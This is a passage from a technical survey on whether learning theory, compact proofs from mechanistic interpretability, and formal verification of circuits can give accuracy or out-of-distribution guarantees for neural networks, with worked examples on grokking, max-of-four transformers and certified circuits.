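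This is good evidence that λ affects which rule training finds, and that it can be used to change OOD behaviour without adding any OOD examples. However, Wang and Murfet learned which networks checked the nesting by testing them on the excluded sequences, not from λ. They also note that the agreement between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior is a hypothesis, not a theorem. With a lot of data, a posterior puts nearly all its probability on one rule unless the two values of λ are almost equal, but training on the original data produced networks of both kinds. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) calls it a central open question whether SLT predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds.

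### The dispute over what SLT explains

Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, even on the source distribution. A low λ means that many nearby weight settings give almost the same loss, but the function need not be simple. Its simplicity depends on how the architecture maps weights to functions, which SLT's general theorems barely cover.

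Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 weights, in which the constant term is a single weight and the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five. Skalse says that, for one data point at x = 1, y = 1, SLT prefers x⁴ to simpler polynomials that fit equally well. This is mistaken. Changing the constant term always changes the prediction at the same rate, so every solution has λ = ½. But a model with one weight w does have the property Skalse wants:

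f(x) = wx + (1 − w + w³(w − 1)) · x⁴

At w = 1 this is the function x, and at w = 0 it is x⁴. Both fit the data point. The error at x = 1 is w³(w − 1), so the squared loss grows as (w − 1)² near w = 1 and as w⁶ near w = 0. This gives λ = 1/2 for x and λ = 1/6 for x⁴. With a million copies of the data point, the formula makes x⁴ about 100 times as probable as x.

Skalse's own explanation is that, in neural networks, simple functions correspond to exponentially more weight settings than complex ones do, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like picking a random setting that fits the data. If a function's probability halves with each extra bit in its description, one with a description ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. Skalse concedes that it is unclear which measure of complexity applies.

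Daniel Murfet, a leading SLT researcher, replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct weight setting, not the length of a function's description. Murfet separated the question of how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all, which SLT comes close to answering, from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Murfet agreed that SLT has no deep explanation for the latter, and Skalse accepted this as an exact statement of the criticism. Both expect SLT to be more useful for understanding phase transitions. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggested that Skalse's post open with the gap between what people want from SLT and what it currently shows.

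The formula for F is exact only as the number of examples n goes to infinity, and a later paper, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that for networks with many weights the errors at realistic n can be enormous. For example, suppose 1,000 weights each affect the loss by only 10⁻⁹ times the square of their value. Each adds ½ to λ, so together they add about 6,900 to λ ln n for a million examples. But a million examples are far too few to constrain these weights, so in practice they barely affect the posterior.

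### Measuring λ in language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer. Researchers estimate it by adding noise to the trained weights while pulling them towards low loss and their original values, then measuring the average rise in loss. Barez and colleagues report that these estimates can differ between models with similar training losses.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated λ at many points in the training of open Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They compared it with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. In theory, a higher λ means fewer nearby weight settings work, so the weights need more precision. Over a large part of training, the required precision rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). Urdshals and colleagues caution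 that the estimates are sensitive to the procedure's settings and probably differ from the true λ.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the geometry of the loss with a circuit. They used ablation and probes to identify 26 components of Pythia-1B that help it choose the next closing bracket in artificial sequences. Removing the directions that record which brackets are open reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it between 58% and 63%.

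They then estimated λ separately for each of the model's 144 components. The ranking by λ correlated fairly well with the ranking by ablation effect (0.64). But on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. The agreement between λ and causal importance may therefore not hold when the distribution changes.

Ji and colleagues also found that the usual estimation procedure moves each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they kept the weights close enough to preserve the predictions, their measure of λ, based on the curvature of the loss, rose without levelling off as they made it more sensitive. This supports the objection about finite data, because the model has no clear boundary between weights that matter and weights that do not, and a single value of λ may therefore not describe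 it well at any realistic amount of data.

### Grokking on modular addition

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on others. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113. It memorised these pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its loss on the other pairs fell sharply only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

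They reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it adds numbers by combining rotations, an algorithm that Levine calls a "clock":

1. Represent each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k.
2. Combine the angles for a and b with identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

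With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network combines five values of k, which makes the correct answer stand out more. The five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five values of k from the output greatly raised the loss, while removing all other values of k lowered it.

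Grokking is generalisation on the source distribution, because the training pairs are a random sample of all pairs. But a network that follows the algorithm exactly is right on every pair, and therefore under every distribution over pairs. To show that this holds for the trained network, we would need to prove that the remaining 5% never changes an answer.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a move from one low-loss region of weights to another. This fits the formula for F if the general rule has a lower λ than memorisation. But when both solutions have nearly zero loss, the posterior gives more probability to the one with lower λ from the start, so the formula alone does not explain why memorisation comes first or how long it lasts. One commenter on Skalse's post argued that gradient descent is very different from Bayesian sampling,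 because some networks never get past memorisation. Skalse replied that memorisation also has some posterior probability, and asked whether it occurs more often than that probability predicts.

Even for modular arithmetic, theory does not predict the details of the circuit. Levine notes that networks trained on related tasks use different sets of frequencies (or their counterparts in other groups) depending on the random initial weights, and lists the probability of each set as an open problem. The choice need not matter for modular addition, where different frequencies can give the same answers, but in the bracket task the difference between runs changes the answers.

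### What an OOD guarantee would require

To give an OOD guarantee, a theory of training would have to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the initial weights and the order of the data, training produces a rule whose target error is at most ε. The theory would have to apply to the actual training procedure with a finite amount of data. It would also have to predict the rule's outputs on target inputs, not just its source loss or its λ, and someone would have to supply the correct labels for those inputs.

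The linear model with two inputs meets these conditions, as long as someone specifies which bit is correct. The bracket task has only experimental evidence. All 100 networks trained with more "almost nested" sequences learned to count. If these runs were independent, this result would give 95% confidence that at least 97% of further runs would also learn to count. They are not fully independent, because they combine ten sets of initial weights with ten orderings of the data. If the task is to check nesting, the result reliably predicts that further runs will fail. A guarantee for a single trained network needs no theory of selection, because the network's weights determine which rule it follows.

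## Accuracy proofs built from a reverse-engineered network

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so one can prove statements about its accuracy. The simplest way to do this is to run the network on every possible input, which is feasible only for tiny tasks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network's algorithm makes a much shorter proof possible. Their paper is the most direct test so far of whether interpretation can produce guarantees.

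### The form of the theorem

Let M be the trained network, D a probability distribution over inputs x and correct answers y, and f a score for the network's output. The theorem gives a number b such that

average of f(y, M(x)) ≥ b, when (x, y) comes from D

If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the network's accuracy.

The proof consists of a program and a general argument. The program takes the weights of any network of a given design and returns a number. The argument shows that this number never exceeds that network's true accuracy. Running the program on the trained weights gives the bound b. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns zero gives a very short proof of a vacuous bound, and a program that tries every input gives a very long proof of the exact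 accuracy.

Unlike a PAC guarantee, this theorem has no δ and does not involve the training data, so it doesn't require test data to resemble them. D can be the target distribution, but someone has to define D and the correct answers precisely enough to calculate with them.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues chose a task for which this is easy. The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct answer is the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, all equally likely under D. The network is a one-layer transformer with 8,320 weights, a single attention component and no multi-layer perceptron. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible sequences.

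An attention component assigns a weight to each number in the sequence and outputs a weighted average of what it reads from them. In this network, the scores for the 64 possible answers come from three parts:

- The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines how much attention each number gets.
- The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines how each number that gets attention changes the answer scores.
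- The direct path carries the last number in the sequence straight to the answer scores, bypassing attention.

Gross and colleagues found that the network attends more to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. In the sequence 20, 50, 7, 49, 50 gets about 77% of the attention, 49 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost none. The OV circuit then raises each number's score roughly in proportion to the attention it got, so the network outputs 50. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one sequence in 7,000 has no larger number. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed its influence on attention, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%.

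Interpretability researchers usually offer this kind of evidence. But the description is only approximately true of the weights, and a proof has to account for everything the description leaves out.

### Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts

Gross and colleagues use what they call pessimal ablation, setting each unexplained part of the network to whichever of its possible values is worst for the correct answer. If the network still answers correctly, it will do so whatever values those parts take.

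For example, suppose the explained parts put the correct answer 7 points ahead of its closest rival, and the direct path changes this lead by anything from −2 to +2, depending on the last number. A proof can use −2 for every sequence, which guarantees a lead of at least 5 without checking the last number. This reduces the number of cases by a factor of 64. If the direct path could change the lead by −8, the same shortcut would fail, even if −8 only ever occurred on sequences where the lead was much larger.

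### From trying every input to shorter proofs

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. The first is brute force, which runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

The second, the cubic proof, uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For a given rival answer, largest number and last number, each remaining number contributes separately to the correct answer's lead over that rival. The worst case therefore repeats whichever remaining number does the most harm, and the proof also assumes the worst order. To show that the network is right on 50, 20, 7, 30, it is enough to check 50, 20, 20, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30. Every sequence to check contains at most three different numbers, so the number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force,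 and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

The other 100 strategies are sub-cubic, which means that they never go through all combinations of three numbers. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group. They also count a sequence as wrong if its second-largest number is too close to the largest, because close numbers can add the most to a wrong answer. Measurements show that when the network attends only to the largest number, the correct answer usually leads by at least 7 points. A number one below the largest can add about 13 points to a wrong answer, but a number three below can add only about 1.1, and a number four below about 0.3. However, these exclusions limit the accuracy that can be proved, which can't exceed 82.5% if the proof covers only sequences in which every number either equals the largest or is at least four below it.

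Several mathematical tricks recover some of the lost accuracy. One of them prevents a proof from making contradictory assumptions. Suppose one part of the network adds y to the lead and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The two effects always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately assumes y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, so it underestimates the lead by 10. The trick moves the average effect of y from one part to the other before the proof takes the two worst cases. Without it, the bound for the main sub-cubic proof falls from 70% to 35%.

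| Proof | Accuracy proved (average) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores and direct path | 61.0% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest error bound for attention scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
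| Sub-cubic, crude error bound for direct path | 0.0003% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last of these proofs covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, fewer than the 64 in which all four numbers are the same.

The savings in computation are much larger on longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%. The same proof strategies worked on all these networks without a new interpretation for each.

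### Measuring how much a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table gives each proof's unexplained dimensionality, a measure that Gross and colleagues introduced to compare how much understanding each proof uses. It is the number of values that the proof has to look up or calculate case by case because the interpretation does not supply them. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, which makes 64 × 64⁴ = 2³⁰ entries. The cubic proof needs only five much smaller tables, such as one of the attention scores for each pair of numbers, with 12,800 entries in all.

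Proofs that leave fewer dimensions unexplained tend to be shorter. This supports the idea that understanding a network makes proofs about it more compact, but the number of unexplained dimensions is little guide to whether the understanding is correct. All the sub-cubic proofs in the table have between 2¹² and 2¹³ unexplained dimensions, yet the accuracy they prove ranges from 70% to almost nothing.

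The bound depends partly on how closely the network matches the interpretation. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that a number's attention score depends only on its size. The bound is generally higher for networks that fit this assumption better, although in the clearest case the fit explains only about 40% of the variation. Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding of the network tend to have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that a shorter description usually loses some detail, so shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds even when the interpretation is good.

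### Why small errors ruin a proof

Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle as "compounding structureless noise". Each part of a network differs slightly from its description, and these differences look random. In practice they mostly cancel, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to assume that they all add up.

Suppose 100 components each change the correct answer's lead by 0.1, up or down, and the lead would otherwise be 5. If the signs are random and independent, the total change is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1, so the answer stays correct. In the worst case, every component lowers the lead, for a total drop of 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the proof fails.

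The difference is greater when errors pass through one layer after another. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by a large matrix of random numbers, scaled so that a typical input keeps its size. Some inputs still double in size. A bound computed separately for each layer has to allow for doubling every time, which gives a factor of 16 after four layers and about 10¹⁵ after fifty. Yet even the worst input to all fifty layers grows only about twelvefold, because the inputs that one layer enlarges most are not the ones that the next layer enlarges most. But showing this requires multiplying the matrices together, which a compact proof is meant to avoid.

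Gross and colleagues measured this effect in one of their networks. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After removing the main pattern from each, they asked how far the leftovers could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores:

| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four leftover matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Best method found that avoids multiplying all four | 5.67 |
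| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 |
| Fastest version of the best method | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7. An error of 5.67 therefore cannot make the network attend more to 49 than to 50. An error of 43 could make it attend more to 44 than to 50, and an error of 2,732 would far exceed the difference in score between 0 and 63. In one proof, replacing the best method with its fastest version lowered the accuracy proved for this network from 64% to 29%.

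All of this happens within a single layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, at least for humans, of why such errors do not build up across a network's layers. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour.

### What the proof covers when the distribution changes

In these experiments the training sequences came from the same uniform distribution as D, so the distribution did not change. But the proof does not rely on this, and it gives more than the single number b. It divides the sequences into groups and shows for each group whether the network is guaranteed to be right. The total probability that a new distribution assigns to the groups where the network is guaranteed to be right is a lower bound on its accuracy under that distribution.

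Recalculating the accuracy bound from the list of certified sequences is better than applying the density-ratio bound. Suppose a new distribution makes no sequence more than ten times as likely as before. The cubic proof's average of 95.3% then implies only that the error is at most 47%, whereas the recalculated bound is exact and may certify accuracy as high as 100%. Without the tenfold limit, a new distribution could concentrate on uncertified sequences and reduce the bound to zero, although the network might still be right on most of them. Gross and colleagues add that a proof designed for uniform inputs may give poor bounds on other distributions because it devotes too little computation to the inputs that have become common.

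Sampling is a much easier way than proof to measure average accuracy on one known distribution. Someone who can write down the distribution and the correct answers can usually also draw examples and test the network on them, and a few hundred are enough for a useful bound. For sequences of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues themselves used sampling to estimate the true accuracy at about 99.5%, well above the 88.4% they could prove. A proof is worth the effort when a rare failure matters or when an adversary chooses the inputs, because no sample can show that a network is right on every one of 10³⁶ sequences.

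The guarantee also has a technical gap, because the general argument applies to exact real numbers, while computers round the result of every operation. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods could bound the difference, but they did not do this.

### Group operations and a dispute between two explanations

A proof can also determine whether an explanation of a network is complete. After *Compact Proofs*, researchers tested this on networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects.

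The 120 possible rearrangements of five objects form the group S₅. Given two of them, the network has to name the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Two earlier papers gave different explanations of how this kind of network works. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiment and concluded that the neurons instead sort rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move a certain object to a certain place.

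Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had missed, and wrote a program that turns an explanation into an accuracy bound:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Bound how much the real network's scores differ from the idealised ones.
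4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

The second step is fast because the idealised network is symmetric. The equivalent in modular addition would be a network whose score for an answer c depends only on c − a − b. If such a network computes 0 + 0 correctly, it computes every sum correctly. Wu and colleagues could therefore check the idealised network on one input instead of all 14,400.

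Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of which were right on every input. Their explanation gave an accuracy bound of at least 95% for 45 of them, in an average of 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20 for brute force. For roughly half the networks, the bound was 0%. They found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons that it requires. The class-based explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

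Ablation-style tests had not exposed this weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier paper's interventions on a network to which the class-based explanation could not apply, and the results still supported that explanation. A high bound is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention. A bound of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation, since the explanation may be partly right and the conversion into a proof too crude.

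The program's bound is valid even if the explanation is false. A wrong explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, which lowers the bound. So nobody has to trust the person or AI system that proposed the explanation.

### Multi-layer perceptrons as numerical integration

Unlike language models, the networks that find the largest number have no multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP in small transformers that add numbers modulo 59 using a variant of the rotation algorithm. Earlier researchers had established what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but could confirm the connection between the two only by trying every input.

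Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. Each of its 512 neurons acts like one of the thin rectangles added up to estimate the area under a curve. For some frequency k, the exact area is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), the score the algorithm needs for each possible answer c.

This makes it possible to bound the MLP's error without running the MLP on any input. The curve never rises or falls by more than 2 per unit of distance, so a rectangle's height at any point is wrong by at most twice the distance from that point to where the rectangle touches the curve. Adding up these maximum errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct output, depending on the frequency, while the true error was 3% to 5%.

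The bound is more than ten times too high because it doesn't account for rectangles that are too tall in one place offsetting rectangles that are too short in another. Yip and colleagues know that this happens but have no fast way to calculate it. The same difficulty arose with the attention scores, but here it occurs in an MLP that researchers understand unusually well. The result is also more limited than the other two because it bounds the error of one component, not the accuracy of the whole network.

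The explanation did not fit every network. Of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, 100 had the expected match between each neuron's input and output frequencies. In those 100, the integral approximated 82% of the frequencies well, and the typical bound for these frequencies was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

### Larger networks

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science. They rate compact proofs highly because the method favours explanations that are both accurate and simple. But they report that nobody knows how to apply it to much larger models and still get informative bounds.

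Such proofs are hard to scale to language models, which may have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens. Even for a single layer with a task as simple as finding the largest number, a proof that checks every combination of three tokens would have to consider about 10¹⁴ cases, and one that checks every combination of two would have to consider 2.5 billion. For most of what language models do, there is also no formula for the correct answer and no way to write down the distribution of inputs.

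*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as another bottleneck. It proposes building proofs from a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features shared by all of a model's layers. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one layer, so a proof would still need an account of how the features in each layer produce those in the next. The approach has not yet led to a complete proof, partly because researchers do not understand the OV circuit well enough. Gross and colleagues had also been unable to shorten the part of their proofs that dealt with this circuit.

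Another possibility is to fine-tune the network to match its interpretation, which would shrink the errors that a proof has to allow for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work on this approach by Jaburi and colleagues, then forthcoming. The guarantee would apply to the altered network, which might perform less well than the original.

### Whether better theorem provers would help

Compact proofs were intended from the start to work with AI. In the talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross asked what it would take to trust an automated system for explaining networks if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow, and answered that the system should produce formal proofs. Gibson gives the same motivation in *Compact Proofs* (2024). According to AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross came to the problem from software verification, having worked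 on the team that verified encryption code for HTTPS.

AI systems have since become strong theorem provers, so they should be able to help with work that researchers now do by hand. An AI system could propose an interpretation, design the program that computes the bound, and prove that the program never overstates a network's accuracy. Errors in the interpretation would do no harm, for the reason Wu and colleagues give.

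AI systems can already shorten mathematical proofs, but the reductions are modest. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) cut the average length of one set of proofs in the proof-checking language Lean by 42%, from 147 to 85. The models in *LeanPolish* (2026) learned to make most of the cuts in their reference edits, but never saved more than the reference did. By comparison, the cubic proof was four million times shorter than brute force. A better prover may also find a more direct chain of reasoning for an ordinary mathematical proof, but a proof about a network is mostly arithmetic on its weights, and rewording the reasoning around that arithmetic saves almost nothing.

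To save arithmetic, a prover has to find a better method of bounding the errors. For the four leftover matrices in the attention scores, a better method lowered the bound from 2,732 to 5.67, and a capable AI system might well find better methods still. But if the errors in a large network cancel for no reason simpler than the weights themselves, every proof that they cancel will be long, however skilled the prover. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is often the case, but they have not proved it.

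## Formal verification of circuits and its limits

Compact proofs bound a network's average accuracy. Neural network verification is an older field with its own software, and it proves worst-case claims that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output. In 2026, researchers applied this software to circuits to prove that a circuit matches its network on infinitely many inputs instead of a sample.

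### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It searches for an allowed input that produces a forbidden output, and either finds one, proves that none exists or runs out of time. For example, the allowed inputs might be all images that differ only slightly from one photograph of a stop sign, and the forbidden outputs might be the labels of all other signs. A proof covers every allowed input, so it holds however often each one occurs under the target distribution.

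A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions, so a verifier can in principle give an exact answer. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and any output above 1.5 is forbidden.

1. Bound each unit separately. Both units output at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. This does not rule out 1.5.
2. Split the region at x = 0. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1.
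3. Neither half allows an output above 1.5, so the claim is proved.

The first step gives bounds that are too pessimistic because, like many compact proofs, it assumes that two effects are at their worst at the same time. Splitting into cases removes this error, but each unit split can double the number of cases, so 30 units may need about a billion. The general problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Practical verifiers combine bounds that are quick to compute with splitting, and stop at a time limit.

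### Pairing a network with its circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing every component outside it, for example at zero, and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that the two outputs stay close across a region of inputs. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which feeds the same input to both and outputs both sets of scores. A verifier then searches the region for any input on which the two sets differ by more than a tolerance δ.

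Their second guarantee covers the values that replace the activations outside the circuit. Setting those activations to zero can create unnatural states, so Hadad and colleagues run the circuit on one input and take the remaining activations from the full network's run on another. The verifier has to show that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's, whichever input in the region supplied those activations. The network produces each part of the resulting state, but it may not produce the two together.

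To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It removes a component permanently only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee without it.

Hadad and colleagues tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) or German traffic signs, or that steer an aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to match the network on three images and on all images within a small distance of them. The table gives average sizes and times for circuits found by sampling and for certified circuits.

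| Task | Components in the network | Size, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Size, certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling takes less than a second, but most of the circuits it finds fail to match the network on some inputs very close to the images used to find them. Adding at most about three components on average was enough to prove that a circuit matched the network near those images. The results were similar when activations were replaced. Depending on the task, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages passed the stricter test.

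For the three classification tasks, these certificates bound only the score of the correct class, so the network and the circuit could still give different answers. In a further experiment on MNIST, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to keep the correct class ahead of the runner-up by at least half the network's margin. The sampled circuits averaged 5 neurons and passed 73% of the time, while the certified circuits needed 12 neurons.

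The regions are also tiny. On MNIST, each pixel could change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. On TaxiNet, raising the limit from 0.005 to 0.01 increased the average to 7.9 of 8 components. A certificate for a realistic range of inputs might therefore need the whole network, in which case the circuit would explain nothing.

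The MNIST network has 10,479 weights, far fewer than any modern language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models, but they expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components that takes two input bits, x₁ and x₂. Component A outputs x₂. B and C both output x₁. D and E both output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. F always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs with XOR, so B cancels C, D cancels E, and the result is x₂.

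A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

| Kind of minimality | What breaks a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component | A, F |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | (No faithful circuit has fewer components) | A |

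The circuit A, B, C is locally minimal because removing any one of the three changes the output, but removing B and C together leaves A, which is faithful. (For quasi-minimality, Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example. That circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.)

Stronger kinds of minimality require more checks. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven checks. Finding a locally minimal circuit through repeated passes that try every component may take up to about 5,000 checks. Finding the smallest circuit by trying every possible one would take 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, checks.

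The search is easier if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, because a single pass that removes components one by one then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. The XOR network lacks this property, since A is faithful but A with B is not. Hadad and colleagues proved that the property holds for a certificate that covers inputs and replaced activations together, provided that any mixture of activations from two inputs could also come from a single input. This condition is demanding because any network in which two components always have the same value fails it. In the XOR network, B and C are always equal, so no input gives B = 0 and C = 1.

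The same property also gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks the guarantee, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The smallest set that includes a member of every such group is the smallest faithful circuit. Checking only groups of up to three components gave a lower bound on its size, and some circuits from the simpler algorithm matched this bound.

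### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

A circuit also depends on the examples that researchers use to find it, and replacing a few of them can produce a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, addressed this with a method that works with any algorithm for finding circuits:

1. Collect a "concept dataset", such as 50 photographs of crocodiles.
2. Delete each photograph with probability p = 0.6, and find a circuit from the rest. Do this for 1,000 random subsets.
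3. Keep a component if a statistical test shows that its selection rate is above a threshold τ = 0.95. Leave out all others.

To see what this guarantees, suppose someone changes r of the photographs. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all the changed ones, and the algorithm then sees the same data as before. The change can therefore lower a component's selection rate by at most 1 − pʳ. A rate above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives

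r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph out of 50.

This is slightly weaker than the paper's theorem, under which a certified component remains certified after any r changes. The argument shows only that the component's selection rate stays above one half. Suppose the algorithm selects a component unless one particular photograph is present. Adding that photograph lowers the selection rate from 100% to 60%, which is below the 95% threshold, so the component drops out of the circuit after a single change.

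For GPT-2, Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. These guarantees use a deletion probability of 0.99, so a random subset contains one prompt on average, and 37% of subsets are empty. A component must be selected in at least 85% of runs, so the outcome depends heavily on what the program does when it has no data.

Anani and colleagues also measured how accurate the circuits are on shifted images. For each class, they switched off everything outside that class's circuit and tested what remained on images of the class. These results for the network ResNet-101 are measurements, and the certificate does not cover them:

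| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred images (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual contexts and poses (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Images chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The rise from 60% to 94% is the "up to 56%" improvement the paper reports. But the crocodile circuit is tested only on crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. This probably explains much of the gap between the circuit's 94% and the whole network's 7%. In practice, choosing the right circuit would require already knowing what the image shows. Anani and colleagues also report each method at the circuit size that did best on each test set, and finding that size requires labelled target data.

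The language results are more informative because the correct answer differs between prompts. On the hardest shifted task, which asks GPT-2 to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, accuracy was 79% for the full model, 85% for ordinary circuits and 91% for certified ones. Certified circuits therefore got six more prompts right out of 100 than ordinary circuits, with the best of several settings.

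There is some evidence that the method removes misleading cues. For the class "digital watch", the certified components respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the dropped components respond to hands and wrists. Wrists appear in only some photographs of watches, so components that detect them are selected in some subsets but not others.

### Why neither certificate covers a new distribution

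Suppose Hadad and colleagues' method proved that a network and its circuit give the same answer throughout some region. Then the network can be wrong only where the circuit is wrong or where the input lies outside the region:

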